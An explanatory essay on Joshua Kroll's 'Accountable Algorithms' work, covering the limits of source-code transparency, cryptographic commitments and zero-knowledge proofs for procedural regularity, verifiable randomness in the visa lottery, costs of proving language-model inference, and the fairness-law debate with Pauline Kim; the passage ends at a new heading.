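# Joshua Kroll on accountable algorithms and the governance of automated systems

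## Kroll's work and the limits of transparency

Joshua A. Kroll is a computer scientist who studies how to hold software accountable when it makes or shapes decisions about people. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2015, spent two years working on cryptography and internet security at the web company Cloudflare, and was a researcher at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. The Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university of the US Navy, lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. According to his biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, he also helped create the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an annual academic meeting on the social effects of computing. His publications listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, range from early papers on Bitcoin to later ones on safety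 engineering for machine learning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI builders could learn from past disasters, cites several of his writings.

The best known of these is *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article that Kroll wrote with six co-authors from computer science, law and policy. It starts from the problem that computers now count votes, approve loans, pick tax returns for audit and help decide who gets a visa, while courts and legislatures still rely on oversight methods they developed for human officials. The article uses "computer system" where others say "algorithm", to include the people, data and organisation around the software.

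Legal scholars had mostly answered this problem with a call for transparency, the disclosure of a system's code, data or rules to outsiders. In 2008 Danielle Citron, a law professor, described automated government decisions as adjudication in secret. In 2014 she and Frank Pasquale, another law professor, called the transparency of scoring systems "essential". Kroll and colleagues took this to be the dominant position in the legal literature and set out to refute it. They argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They somewhat oversimplified the opposing position, since a 2010 article by Pasquale that they cite has "qualified transparency" in its title, which does not mean disclosing everything to everyone. It therefore matters whether each of their arguments applies only to publishing a system or also to showing it to a regulator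 or a judge.

### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis, one of two ways to examine software, means reading the code without running it. It can establish what kinds of data a program takes in, what kinds of output it can produce, and where its behaviour branches, for instance at an income threshold. Transparency advocates depend on static analysis because their claim that disclosure lets outsiders understand a system assumes that outsiders can learn a program's behaviour by reading its code.

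People who read a program's source code often cannot tell how it will behave. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed most internet users. It came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, yet nobody noticed it for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding this kind of mistake missed it. A program's behavior also depends on the environment in which it runs. The same line of code can do different things with different versions of the shared software it calls on, and a program that uses the time of day to start its random numbers will draw a different sample each time it runs. Machine learning is harder still to assess this way, because the source code shows only the method of learning, not the rule that the method extracted from the data.

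Dynamic testing means running the program and observing what it does, either on the inputs it normally receives or on inputs the tester chooses. This shows how the program behaves only in the cases tried, and a form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers. Testers do better when they can see the code ("white-box" testing) than when they see only inputs and outputs ("black-box" testing). Reading the code and testing the program also complement each other. If a reading of the code establishes that the program treats a whole class of inputs identically, one test covers the class.

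Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a predictable test reveals little about a program written to pass it. Kroll used the case in a 2016 post on the law blog Balkinization. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A tester who followed the federal procedure would therefore never see the higher emissions.

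Even so, measurement led to Volkswagen's exposure. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, a trade association report, describes how an independent analysis raised questions about the cars' emissions, federal and Californian regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted what it had done. On this account, outsiders could find out that something was wrong without the source code, but finding out what it was required an authority that the company had to answer.

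The scandal also led Zeynep Tufekci, in a newspaper article quoted in mathbabe's *Interrogating algorithms* (2015), to ask for "auditable and hard-to-tamper-with logs" that regulators could inspect, much as inspectors check slot machines in casinos. Her proposal depends on the logs being hard to tamper with. As Kroll and colleagues point out, a log is an ordinary file, and whoever controls the computer can rewrite it to show events that never happened.

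### What no general method can decide

Better tools will not close all of these gaps, for a mathematical reason. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a decider existed. A programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. The second program then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so the decider cannot exist.

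H. G. Rice later extended the result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. For example, if a checker could decide whether any given program will ever print DENY, it could also solve Turing's problem of whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. To test a program, one would write a new program that runs the original silently and then prints DENY. The new program prints DENY exactly when the original finishes, so the checker's answer for one would settle the question for the other. Similar constructions work for other nontrivial properties, whether or not they matter legally.

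This theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from proving a particular fact about a particular program. Engineers look for facts that hold whatever input a program receives, such as which users can open which records. They call these facts invariants, and the invariants a program ought to have make up its specification. Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain of a property unless the designers built the system to guarantee it. That is stronger than the theorem supports, and the article itself grants that advanced analysis can sometimes establish invariants in existing code. Designing systems to guarantee important properties is still good advice, because a proof is far easier to get when the programmer wrote the code with the proof in mind.

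The lack of a proof can have serious consequences. The article describes a radiation machine whose makers got it approved for patients based on their own claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, and six accidents followed, killing three people. But even a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be unlawful or foolish.

### Four arguments against relying on disclosure

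Kroll and colleagues first argue that some decision rules need to stay secret. If the tax authority published the signs that lead it to audit a return, cheats would avoid those signs, which would then stop predicting fraud. A lender's underwriting formula may be a trade secret, and statutes restrict the disclosure of some medical and financial data. They concede in a footnote that the risk of gaming depends on what the system measures. People can easily alter a weak proxy, but a feature closely tied to the quality being assessed, such as annual income for creditworthiness, is harder to change. An applicant who actually raises their income has also become a better borrower.

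These are all objections to making code public. They don't rule out review by a judge or regulator, who can read the code under seal. Kroll and his coauthors accept this, suggesting that lawmakers might demand disclosure "at least to courts" from firms that do not adopt their technical tools.

Some courts have accepted the secrecy argument even against criminal defendants. Rebecca Wexler, writing for The Marshall Project, describes a defendant named Chubbs who wanted to know whether the DNA-matching software in his case properly implemented established scientific procedures. The manufacturer objected that the defence lawyer might steal or copy the code. The court refused the request, so Chubbs could question the state's expert witness but not examine the tool the witness relied on. Courts in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Florida, among others, ruled the same way. An order binding the lawyer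 to confidentiality would seem to meet the manufacturer's worry, so these rulings are hard to defend on the article's reasoning.

Another objection to inspection behind closed doors is that it leaves oversight to an expert elite. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* raises this objection and argues that disclosure duties should rest on direct participation and community control. A sealed review can establish that an agency followed its rule, but it gives the people who live under the rule no say in what the rule should be. For them, publication has a value that a regulator's report cannot replace.

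The next argument is that disclosed code may be hard to test if nobody designed it for review. A regulator faces much the same obstacles as the public. Even an inspector with a court order cannot try every input, and Rice's theorem still limits what the inspector can determine by analyzing the code. But the inspector may get access to the data, the operating environment and the engineers, which a reader of published code usually will not. This access helps a good deal with ordinary software, but it helps with machine learning only if the inspector asks for the right things. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argued that the usual proposal, disclosing a system's variables and their weights, falls short, and that any meaningful regime must also cover the data on which the developers trained it.

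Even complete disclosure cannot prove that a random draw was fair. If officials publish a lottery's code, the list of entrants, the details of the machine and the result, an observer still cannot rule out that they reran the draw until they liked the winners, because even code that works properly gives different numbers each time. A judge with access to every file could not rule it out either. Of the four arguments, only this one holds fully against every kind of disclosure, and the solution is to redesign the lottery.

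Finally, systems change. Engineers adjust search rankings and spam filters all the time, and some learning systems update their rule after every decision, so a copy is out of date before the public or a regulator has read it. This is a good argument against relying on a single copy, but a regulator who can make the operator keep every version, with a record of when each was in use, mostly avoids the problem.

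Even when a rule is public, a traveller whom guards pull aside at an airport can still wonder whether the rule or an official singled them out. The traveller has no assurance of what Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity, meaning that decisions are made under one set of rules, fixed in advance and applied consistently. Individuals cannot get this assurance by checking their own cases, because someone whom an official wrongly favoured has no reason to complain, and discrimination may show only in a comparison across many people.

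### Auditing from the outside

Outsiders can test a system whose code is secret by giving it inputs and comparing the outputs. Researchers used this method to study human decisions long before computers made them. The legal scholar Ian Ayres sent people to bargain for new cars and found that women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when they used the same negotiating strategy. Kroll and colleagues rank such black-box evaluation as the least powerful of the available methods because it covers few of the possible inputs and reveals little about causes. When a program treats two similar people differently, programmers may have written a special case for one of them, the two may fall on either side of a sensible boundary, or the rule may be so sensitive that a trivial difference changes the result.

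The article gives the example of a 2015 experiment on online advertising, in which Datta and colleagues showed that changing a user's gender changed which advertisements appeared, including those for highly paid jobs. They could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold beyond their own data. In his Balkinization post, Kroll adds that a credit application may contain the applicant's gender, or an address from which one could infer race, although the law forbids the lender to use either. Inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal whether a forbidden fact affected the decision about one applicant, but a broad set of tests can reveal some kinds of discrimination across many applicants.

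That last concession matters more than the ranking suggests. White-box testing is stronger, but it requires the code, which people who suspect unfair treatment usually cannot get. Ayres, Datta and the measurements of Volkswagen's cars each established a difference in treatment that someone then had to explain. An outside audit can be very good evidence that something is wrong with a system, though it is poor evidence that the system is sound.

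### Whether any system is beyond understanding

In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*), Kroll (2018) calls it a category error to conclude from these limits that some systems are inscrutable. He argues that people look for understanding in the machinery, while responsibility lies with those who built it and put it to use.

Kroll's argument starts from the premise that people build software for a purpose and make choices along the way. An overseer can therefore ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the builders considered, and why they rejected them. Kroll calls this "intensional" understanding, after the logician's term for defining a collection by a rule for membership. The premise is sound for a visa lottery or a credit score, but shakier for a general-purpose language model, which a developer sells to customers who decide later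 what to do with it. Knowledge of the design then stays with the developer while the customer chooses the purpose, so each can answer only some of the overseer's questions.

Kroll's second premise is that whoever deploys a system has judged it adequate for the job, at least informally, and so must have reasons that others can examine. In advertising, for example, he notes that hardly anyone can tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement at a particular moment, yet companies keep paying for these systems because they are profitable and meet targets such as the share of users who click. This is true, but it also shows how limited such reasons can be. A good click rate may justify the system to shareholders, but it doesn't explain why a woman never sees the advertisements for well-paid jobs.

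Where design records are missing or kept secret, Kroll turns to "extensional" understanding, which comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Operators already do this to protect their investment, and outsiders can do some of it. He cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that scores arrestees for their risk of rearrest. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. But the 2017 article had argued that no amount of testing makes an observer certain about untested cases. The later paper repeats that audits can never guarantee to uncover a mechanism, but relies on them more.

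Kroll infers from these premises that opacity is a product of power. The people in charge of a system know enough about it, or could find out, and the people it affects don't know because those in charge don't inform them. Volkswagen is one example, since the company knew what its software did. The DNA cases are another, since courts let a manufacturer withhold its code. Kroll adds that even good data achieves nothing if the authorities fail to act on it.

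Kroll grants that machine-learning systems are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, but he argues that using one without that understanding is a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". Where the technology is inadequate to the task, he calls using it malpractice. He answers those who blame complexity by pointing out that aircraft systems are also complex and still come with robust guarantees.

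The comparison with aircraft is the weakest step in the argument. Engineers can give guarantees about flight software because they can write down what each module must do and check the code against that. A large language model has billions of numerical weights set by training rather than chosen individually by engineers, and nobody has fully specified what counts as a good answer to an arbitrary question. Its makers can know the training data, the design decisions and the test results and still be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another. They are not hiding the explanation, and publishing every weight would not provide it.

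Kroll's paper makes two claims. The modest one is that no system is wholly inscrutable, because there is always something to learn about its purpose, design and results, and the people in charge can be made to disclose it. This is also true of large models. The bolder claim is that technologies "can always be understood" and that a lack of understanding is always somebody's choice. For large models, this holds only in the sense that a company could have decided not to use the model. That is still a real choice, and the company can be held accountable for it.

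It can be reasonable to use a system without understanding how it works. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls the philosopher Paul Humphreys's point, made about thirty years ago, that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate quantities by repeated random sampling, even though they were inscrutable in practice. The parallel supports Kroll's view that validation matters more than a mechanical account of each output. But validation requires something to check the results against. A physicist can often compare a simulation with an experiment or a known solution, while an agency that scores people for risk may wait years to learn whether it was right and may never learn what would have happened to the people it turned away.

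For the same reason, Kroll has little faith in a legal right to an explanation of each decision. A system can attach a plausible "just-so" story to a wrong answer, and people already tend to believe a machine's output. He would rather have operators disclose their assumptions, design choices and grounds for thinking the system adequate. A court could then ask whether those grounds were good enough, as it does with a doctor's decisions. Medicine, however, has a settled body of practice for judging doctors. In 2018 Kroll wrote that, for software, the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored".

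## Procedural regularity and how software can prove it

An overseer can answer some questions about a system without any settled standard of responsible behaviour. One is whether an agency decided every case by the same rule or made exceptions for people it liked or disliked. This is the question of procedural regularity, which Kroll and colleagues treat as a baseline for most automated decisions. They break it down into four guarantees:

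- The decisionmaker used the same policy for every decision.
- The decisionmaker specified the policy in full, and recorded it reliably, before knowing who the subjects would be.
- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

Recording the policy early makes it harder to tailor a rule to a particular person. A tax authority can single someone out without naming them by giving extra weight to a postcode, gender and birth month that together may match only one filer.

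Procedural regularity comes from American constitutional law. In *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1894), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff had received due process because the law applied to everyone in her position and wasn't made for her case. Due process usually also includes notice and a chance to be heard, which the four guarantees don't provide. An agency could satisfy all four without ever showing its rule to the people it judges. Kroll and his co-authors accept this because they want a method that works when the rule has to stay secret.

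In his Balkinization post, Kroll calls it "fruitless" to ask whether a system is fair or lawful without first establishing procedural regularity. That is too strong, because outside audits have found unequal treatment in systems whose rules the auditors could not see. But procedural regularity makes such findings more useful, because if one rule decided every case, a fault in the rule affects everyone it applied to.

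### Proving that code meets its specification

Software verification uses logic to prove that a program has a given invariant on every possible input, while testing can confirm it only for the inputs tried. Suppose a lottery program shuffles a list of entrants by repeatedly swapping two names. Before the first swap, the list contains exactly the people who entered. Each swap changes the order of the names without adding or removing any, so the list still contains exactly those people when the program finishes, however long it is.

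Real programs need many such statements, and programmers use software to check them. Some attach the statements to existing code, while others write the program and its proof together in a tool such as Coq. A model checker instead searches all possible inputs for one that breaks the invariant. With "proof-carrying code", the user's computer checks the proof just before running the program, so the user doesn't have to trust the programmer. Before the article appeared, Airbus had used verification for aircraft software, and researchers had verified seL4, the core of an operating system.

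The proof about the shuffle doesn't show that the order was random, that the list of entrants was genuine, or that the operator ran the verified program. Many American jurisdictions require officials to certify voting software before an election, but the article reports that polling places have often used newer, uncertified versions to get a feature or a bug fix. In 2012 a last-minute update in Ohio led to a lawsuit.

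### Sealing a rule before using it

A cryptographic commitment ties an operator to one version of a program. In a common construction, the operator joins the program file to a long random number, called the opening key, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. The operator publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and keeps the file and the key. To open the commitment later, the operator gives the file and key to a court, which repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published string.

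A commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that give the same string. If an agency swapped a discriminatory policy for a neutral one when a lawsuit began, it could not feasibly find a key that made the new policy match the original string. A commitment is also hiding, which means the string reveals nothing about the file. Hiding depends on the random key. If an agency committed to the word "deny" without one, an observer could hash both "grant" and "deny" and see which matched.

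An operator can still seal gibberish, destroy the key or refuse to hand it over. Everyone can then see that the operator misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues reply that an authority can punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing file, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. This is a good answer where the penalty for a missing file is at least as heavy as the penalty for what the file might have revealed.

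### Proof without disclosure

A commitment by itself doesn't show that the sealed rule produced a particular decision. To show this, the article proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

The cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s how such a proof can work. Suppose someone has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a sceptic without showing the map. The prover shuffles the colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and publishes a commitment to each country's new colour. The sceptic picks one border, and the prover opens the commitments for the countries on either side. If the colours differ, the prover and sceptic repeat the process with a fresh shuffle. The sceptic sees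 only two different colours in random order, and so learns nothing about the colouring. A prover without a valid colouring must leave at least one bad border in every round. On a map with 100 borders, a cheat therefore has at most a 99% chance of surviving one round, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

The example matters because one can translate the statement "this program, given this input, produces this output" into a colouring puzzle. Modern systems use equations instead of maps and produce a single proof that anyone can check without interacting with the prover.

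For each decision, the decisionmaker publishes three commitments: A to the policy, B to the inputs and C to the outcome. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in A to the inputs in B gives the outcome in C. A taxpayer who receives the keys to B and C can check that they contain the right tax return and the right decision, while A stays sealed. If A is the same for every decision, the decisionmaker used the same policy for all of them. The proof also shows if the decisionmaker sealed gibberish in A, but it cannot stop anyone from destroying the key afterwards.

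Kroll introduced this scheme in his doctoral dissertation, also called "Accountable Algorithms", which he was scheduled to defend on 21 August 2015 (Gotsis, 2015). His adviser was the computer scientist Edward Felten. In a later talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, Kroll proposed extending the logs to show that a developer trained a model on particular data or that the model ignores a sensitive input.

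The dissertation's security analysis was informal and considered only whether the protocol would catch a dishonest authority. Others then found that a dishonest subject could falsely accuse an honest authority. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) repairs this flaw. In its version, the subject commits to the input and signs the commitment, and the authority posts the signed commitment in a public log and signs its reply, so neither side can lie about what the subject sent. A computer took about two hours to verify that the repaired protocol identifies whoever cheated, and about half an hour for an alternative repair closer to Kroll's design.

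Two weaknesses remain. The authority can stall the process, and whoever judges a dispute sometimes needs an independent way to learn whether the result was correct. Künnemann and colleagues also left out the part of Kroll's protocol that generates random numbers, so their proofs don't cover a lottery.

### Random choices that others can check

Randomness needs separate treatment because a fair draw can produce any result, so no result proves cheating. An operator could secretly run a lottery many times and publish a run that a chosen entrant won as if it were the only one. A computer can make thousands of runs in minutes. If the entrant has a 1-in-100 chance of winning each run, the chance of at least one win in 300 runs is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

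To prevent this, designers can have the program calculate all its random values from one short random number, called a seed. Anyone who has the seed can replay the draw exactly. But an operator who could choose the seed could try 300 of them and keep the one that gave the result they wanted, so the seed has to come from a source the operator can't control.

Felten, a co-author of the 2017 article, had described a simple way to do this in a 2012 blog post, *Accountable Algorithms: An Example*. His example was an airport checkpoint that searches 5% of travellers at random. In the morning, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A public formula takes the key and a traveller's name and returns "search" or "don't search". Travellers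 can't predict the answer because they don't know the secret number. In the evening, the TSA reveals the number, and anyone it searched can check the number against the commitment and redo the calculation.

The agency could not have picked a number to cancel out the dice, because it committed to its number before anyone rolled them. If the sum wraps round, as hours do on a clock, the key is as random as the dice, whatever number the agency chose. Felten noted that the method detects cheating afterwards but does not prevent it. Several readers objected that a smuggler could send someone through first to see whether a particular name triggered a search. Felten agreed that the formula should use an identifier the traveller cannot change, and suggested searching anyone who came through a second time.

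Another gap in the scheme is that the agency knows the key all day, so an official could tell a friend in the morning whether to expect a search. The 2017 article therefore requires that the outcome be unpredictable as well as outside anyone's control.

Kroll and colleagues recommend creating the seed by mixing a random value from a trusted third party with a value the decisionmaker chose and an identifier the decisionmaker cannot alter, such as a social security number. Subjects can also add a number of their own on the application form. Mixing helps because people may distrust any single source. Someone can weight dice, or chill some of the balls in a lottery machine and pick out the cold ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes fresh random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the institute had earlier standardised a random number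 generator in which the National Security Agency very probably planted a back door.

An operator that can choose the order in which it decides cases can manipulate the results even with a good seed. It could calculate the random values in advance and put a favoured applicant in a lucky position. The article proposes that the operator commit to the order before anyone generates the seed.

### The visa lottery

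The article applies these ideas to the diversity visa lottery, through which the US State Department grants permanent residence to about 50,000 people a year from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants by country of birth into six regions and puts each region's applicants in random order. It then selects applicants from the top of each list, using a formula based on recent immigration to set the number for each region. It screens the winners for eligibility, and in some years it draws extra names to replace those who drop out or fail.

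Some applicants suspect the US government of picking its friends as lottery winners. This suspicion can endanger the winners, because people at home may take a visa as evidence of secret collaboration with the United States. The department also initially announced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery, which the article attributes to programming errors and lax management.

Publishing everything would not settle the suspicions. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw. Publication would also reveal who applied, which applicants don't want. If the department published record numbers instead of names, it could wait for the draw and then assign the winning numbers to people it favoured.

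In the redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register long before the draw. It also fixes its own random value, which is one part of the seed, before it accepts any applications. Once applications close, it commits to the data in each one. It then holds a public ceremony, or works with independent organisations, to produce the rest of the seed. The program combines the seed with a number derived from each application to put the applicants in order. The department announces the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code, run on the committed applications, produced this result. A court or auditor can open the commitments later without making the applications public.

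This would rule out secret reruns and let winners show that they won by chance. It would do less about errors like those in the 2012 lottery. If the sealed code contained a bug, the proof would still show that the department had run the code faithfully. The authors therefore want an oversight body to confirm that the code follows the statute, and they ask the department to write code that makes this easy to check.

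They also admit that the department could add invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked. This is technically difficult to prevent, and they point to research on electronic voting, where officials must also show that they counted no fake ballots.

### False inputs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the decisionmaker applied the rule to the data it recorded. It does not show that the data is correct, and invented applicants are only one way it can be wrong. A subject who can open B will notice a mistake in their own file, but may have no reason to report one in their favour. A court can compel the decisionmaker to reveal the inputs, but it then needs other evidence of what they should have been.

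Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that more cryptography cannot remove this difficulty in general. They showed that no method can verify all claims that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, while keeping the underlying data secret. For example, a company might claim to have a molecule that passes a set of tests. To confirm this independently, a sceptic must submit the molecule for testing, which reveals the secret. The result holds even if the sceptic can spend far longer checking than the original work took.

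The difficulty disappears if the outside source signs its answers. An employer could sign a statement of someone's income, and a lender could then prove that it had used a validly signed figure without revealing the figure. This is practical for many official decisions, since tax offices, banks and doctors already issue documents. Someone still has to trust the signer, who may be mistaken or corrupt.

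### What the tools cost

In 2017, Kroll and colleagues wrote that completely verifying a program was expensive and required specialists, but predicted that the cost would probably "drop precipitously in the coming decades". Once that happened, they expected software companies to adopt verification widely, because it eliminates many types of bugs and reduces security risks. A short program such as a lottery is far easier to verify than an operating system, so an agency that runs one has less reason to object to the cost.

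Zero-knowledge proofs add work to every decision, and the work grows with the size of the calculation. The article conceded that its methods could be inefficient for some applications. A visa lottery needs little more than a sort, but a large language model performs billions of operations for each word, so proving its output is much harder. *DiFR* (2025) called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for these models in commercial use. It cited one system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token, a word or piece of a word, from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter model at 388.3 seconds to make a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it.

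By November 2026 the cost had fallen considerably. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one processor for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Its developers proved that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not formally verify them.

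By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's single most likely next token after a given stretch of text, and it doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots usually use to pick their words. A Sable proof covers the whole reply. When the model samples at random, its choices follow from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the customer, the method Kroll and his co-authors recommended for lotteries.

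Sable also shows that making a language model reproducible can change its output. Language models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can vary with the hardware program or the other requests the machine is processing. Solberg therefore replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Its first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard text. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An agency using such a system would have to assess and deploy the whole-number version, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

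To prove decisions made over many years, a system also needs a commitment that stays secure for that long. FlashProve's hidden commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs before it risks revealing the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by masking each proof with fresh randomness.

Deciding what a program should do remains just as hard when proofs take less computation. In a talk at Microsoft about his doctoral work, Kroll pointed out that laws are often ambiguous because legislators could not have agreed on a precise text. People act on their best guess at what the law allows, and courts settle disputes afterwards. He therefore designed his protocol to preserve evidence for later review, even when nobody could write a complete specification at the start.

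## Accountability when people disagree about what is fair

A lender could seal a rule in advance, prove that it applied the rule to every applicant, and still turn away most black applicants for no good reason. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a practice good policy. In Part III of their article, they therefore ask what else designers could build into a system and prove. They use nondiscrimination as their example but decline to define discrimination, calling its definition a fundamental and contested question.

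### Why ignoring race does not remove it

A lender could easily prove that its program never reads an applicant's race or sex, but this would prove little because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for them. Time spent in previous jobs may indicate sex, since some women leave work to have children, which lowers the average for women. Deleting these proxies can also remove useful information, because a postcode may reflect local policies that a lender has good reason to consider.

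Machine learning adds to the problem because the program learns its rules from past decisions, including prejudiced ones. Between 2004 and 2012, 83% of the people New York police stopped under stop-and-frisk were black or Hispanic, compared with 52% of residents. A program that learned from those stops could direct officers to the same groups again.

Ignoring a sensitive fact can even cause unfairness. Suppose a social network flags profiles with unique names as probable fakes. This works for most users of European descent, who share their names with many others. But some cultures, especially Native American ones, value unique names, so the program would wrongly flag their members more often. To avoid this, it would have to take the user's background into account.

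### What the fairness methods offered

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed "fairness through awareness", a method that uses sensitive facts openly. Someone first chooses a measure, d(x, y), of how different two people x and y are for the purpose of the decision. Under this definition, the program is fair if the difference between their chances of any outcome never exceeds d(x, y). If two loan applicants differ by 0.05 and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 55% and 65%. Designers can impose this limit while the program learns, but someone still has to decide which differences between people count.

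Another definition, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive each outcome. Kroll and colleagues show how a company could satisfy it in bad faith, by interviewing equal shares of minority and other applicants while inviting only unqualified minority candidates to apply. Richard Zemel and colleagues had built parity into the data by replacing each person with one of several typical profiles, so that members of a protected group were as likely as anyone else to get each profile. A later program given only the profiles could not tell the groups apart, and the method predicted nearly as well as its competitors on real data.

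The article also recommends some randomness. If a hiring program has learned from biased records to rate women poorly, the employer will hire few of them and never discover the mistake. The employer could occasionally hire people the program rates poorly, track how they do, and correct the program.

Most of these methods need data on race or sex, at least during design, but American rules generally bar lenders from asking for it. The article acknowledges that using the methods would require a change in policy.

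### The firefighters' exam

The article's legal argument for dealing with bias in advance rests on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of race (disparate treatment). It also restricts disparate impact, where a neutral rule produces worse results for one group. New Haven had given its firefighters a promotion exam that minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city discarded the results, and candidates who had expected promotion sued. The Court ruled for them, holding that an employer may take such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

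Kroll and his co-authors inferred that organisations "may be legally barred from revising processes to correct for discrimination after the fact". They said the safest path was to design against discrimination from the start.

### Kim's reply

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, challenged the article's legal argument and its reliance on technical tools. She argued that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, so no technical design can rule it out.

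Random hires, for example, expose a program's mistake only if the employer judges their work fairly, and a supervisor who is biased against women will mark down even the women hired at random. Women may also get less done because colleagues harass them or nobody mentors them. In either case, the new data would confirm the program's old prediction. The employer would also have to keep supervisors from knowing which employees the program had picked at random, and a court using this method would have to release some defendants at random. Dwork's definition has a similar weakness, because even if everyone agrees that leadership matters for a job, the employer may measure it through biased evaluations.

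Kim concluded that organisations must audit their systems by comparing actual results across groups. She accepted that an audit cannot identify exactly how discrimination arises, but argued that looking at results is the only way to tell whether it is happening.

Kim argued that the firefighters won because the city took something from identifiable people who had relied on the exam. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had hired someone to record the study materials, and another candidate had given up a part-time job to study. People who apply to a call centre next month have no such stake in the current version of its hiring program. If the company finds that the program screens out minorities without good reason, it can change the program for future applicants without meeting the "strong basis in evidence" test. The majority in *Ricci* itself said that employers may consider how to make a test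 fair to all races before they give it.

Kim cited two later cases. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a white officer who had scored highest on an exam that the city then replaced. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a court allowed the city to let a promotion list expire while its lawyers reviewed complaints from minority firefighters.

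Kim's reading is better for hiring that continues month after month, although the Buffalo case supports it less directly than she suggests. An expert had told the city that its exam relied on a 30-year-old analysis of the job, so the city had another reason to replace it. Her reading is less useful to an agency that has already announced its decisions. An agency that sealed a rule, ran it and published the winners would be in much the same position as New Haven and could safely correct only the next round. The article's advice to design early is still good in such cases.

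The two sides were closer than Kim's reply implies. Kroll and colleagues had already said that new data will preserve systemic discrimination, that later review should work alongside good design, and that no fixed rule can guarantee compliance with discrimination law. But Kim argued convincingly for two points they had not accepted, that audits of results are essential and that an employer may freely act on what an audit finds.

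Allowing employers to correct a program achieves little if nobody presses them to check it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and workers can still sue under it, but a rejected applicant rarely has the data on other applicants that would reveal a pattern. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that Kim now wants to combine discrimination law with broader regulation of algorithms.

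### One word with several meanings

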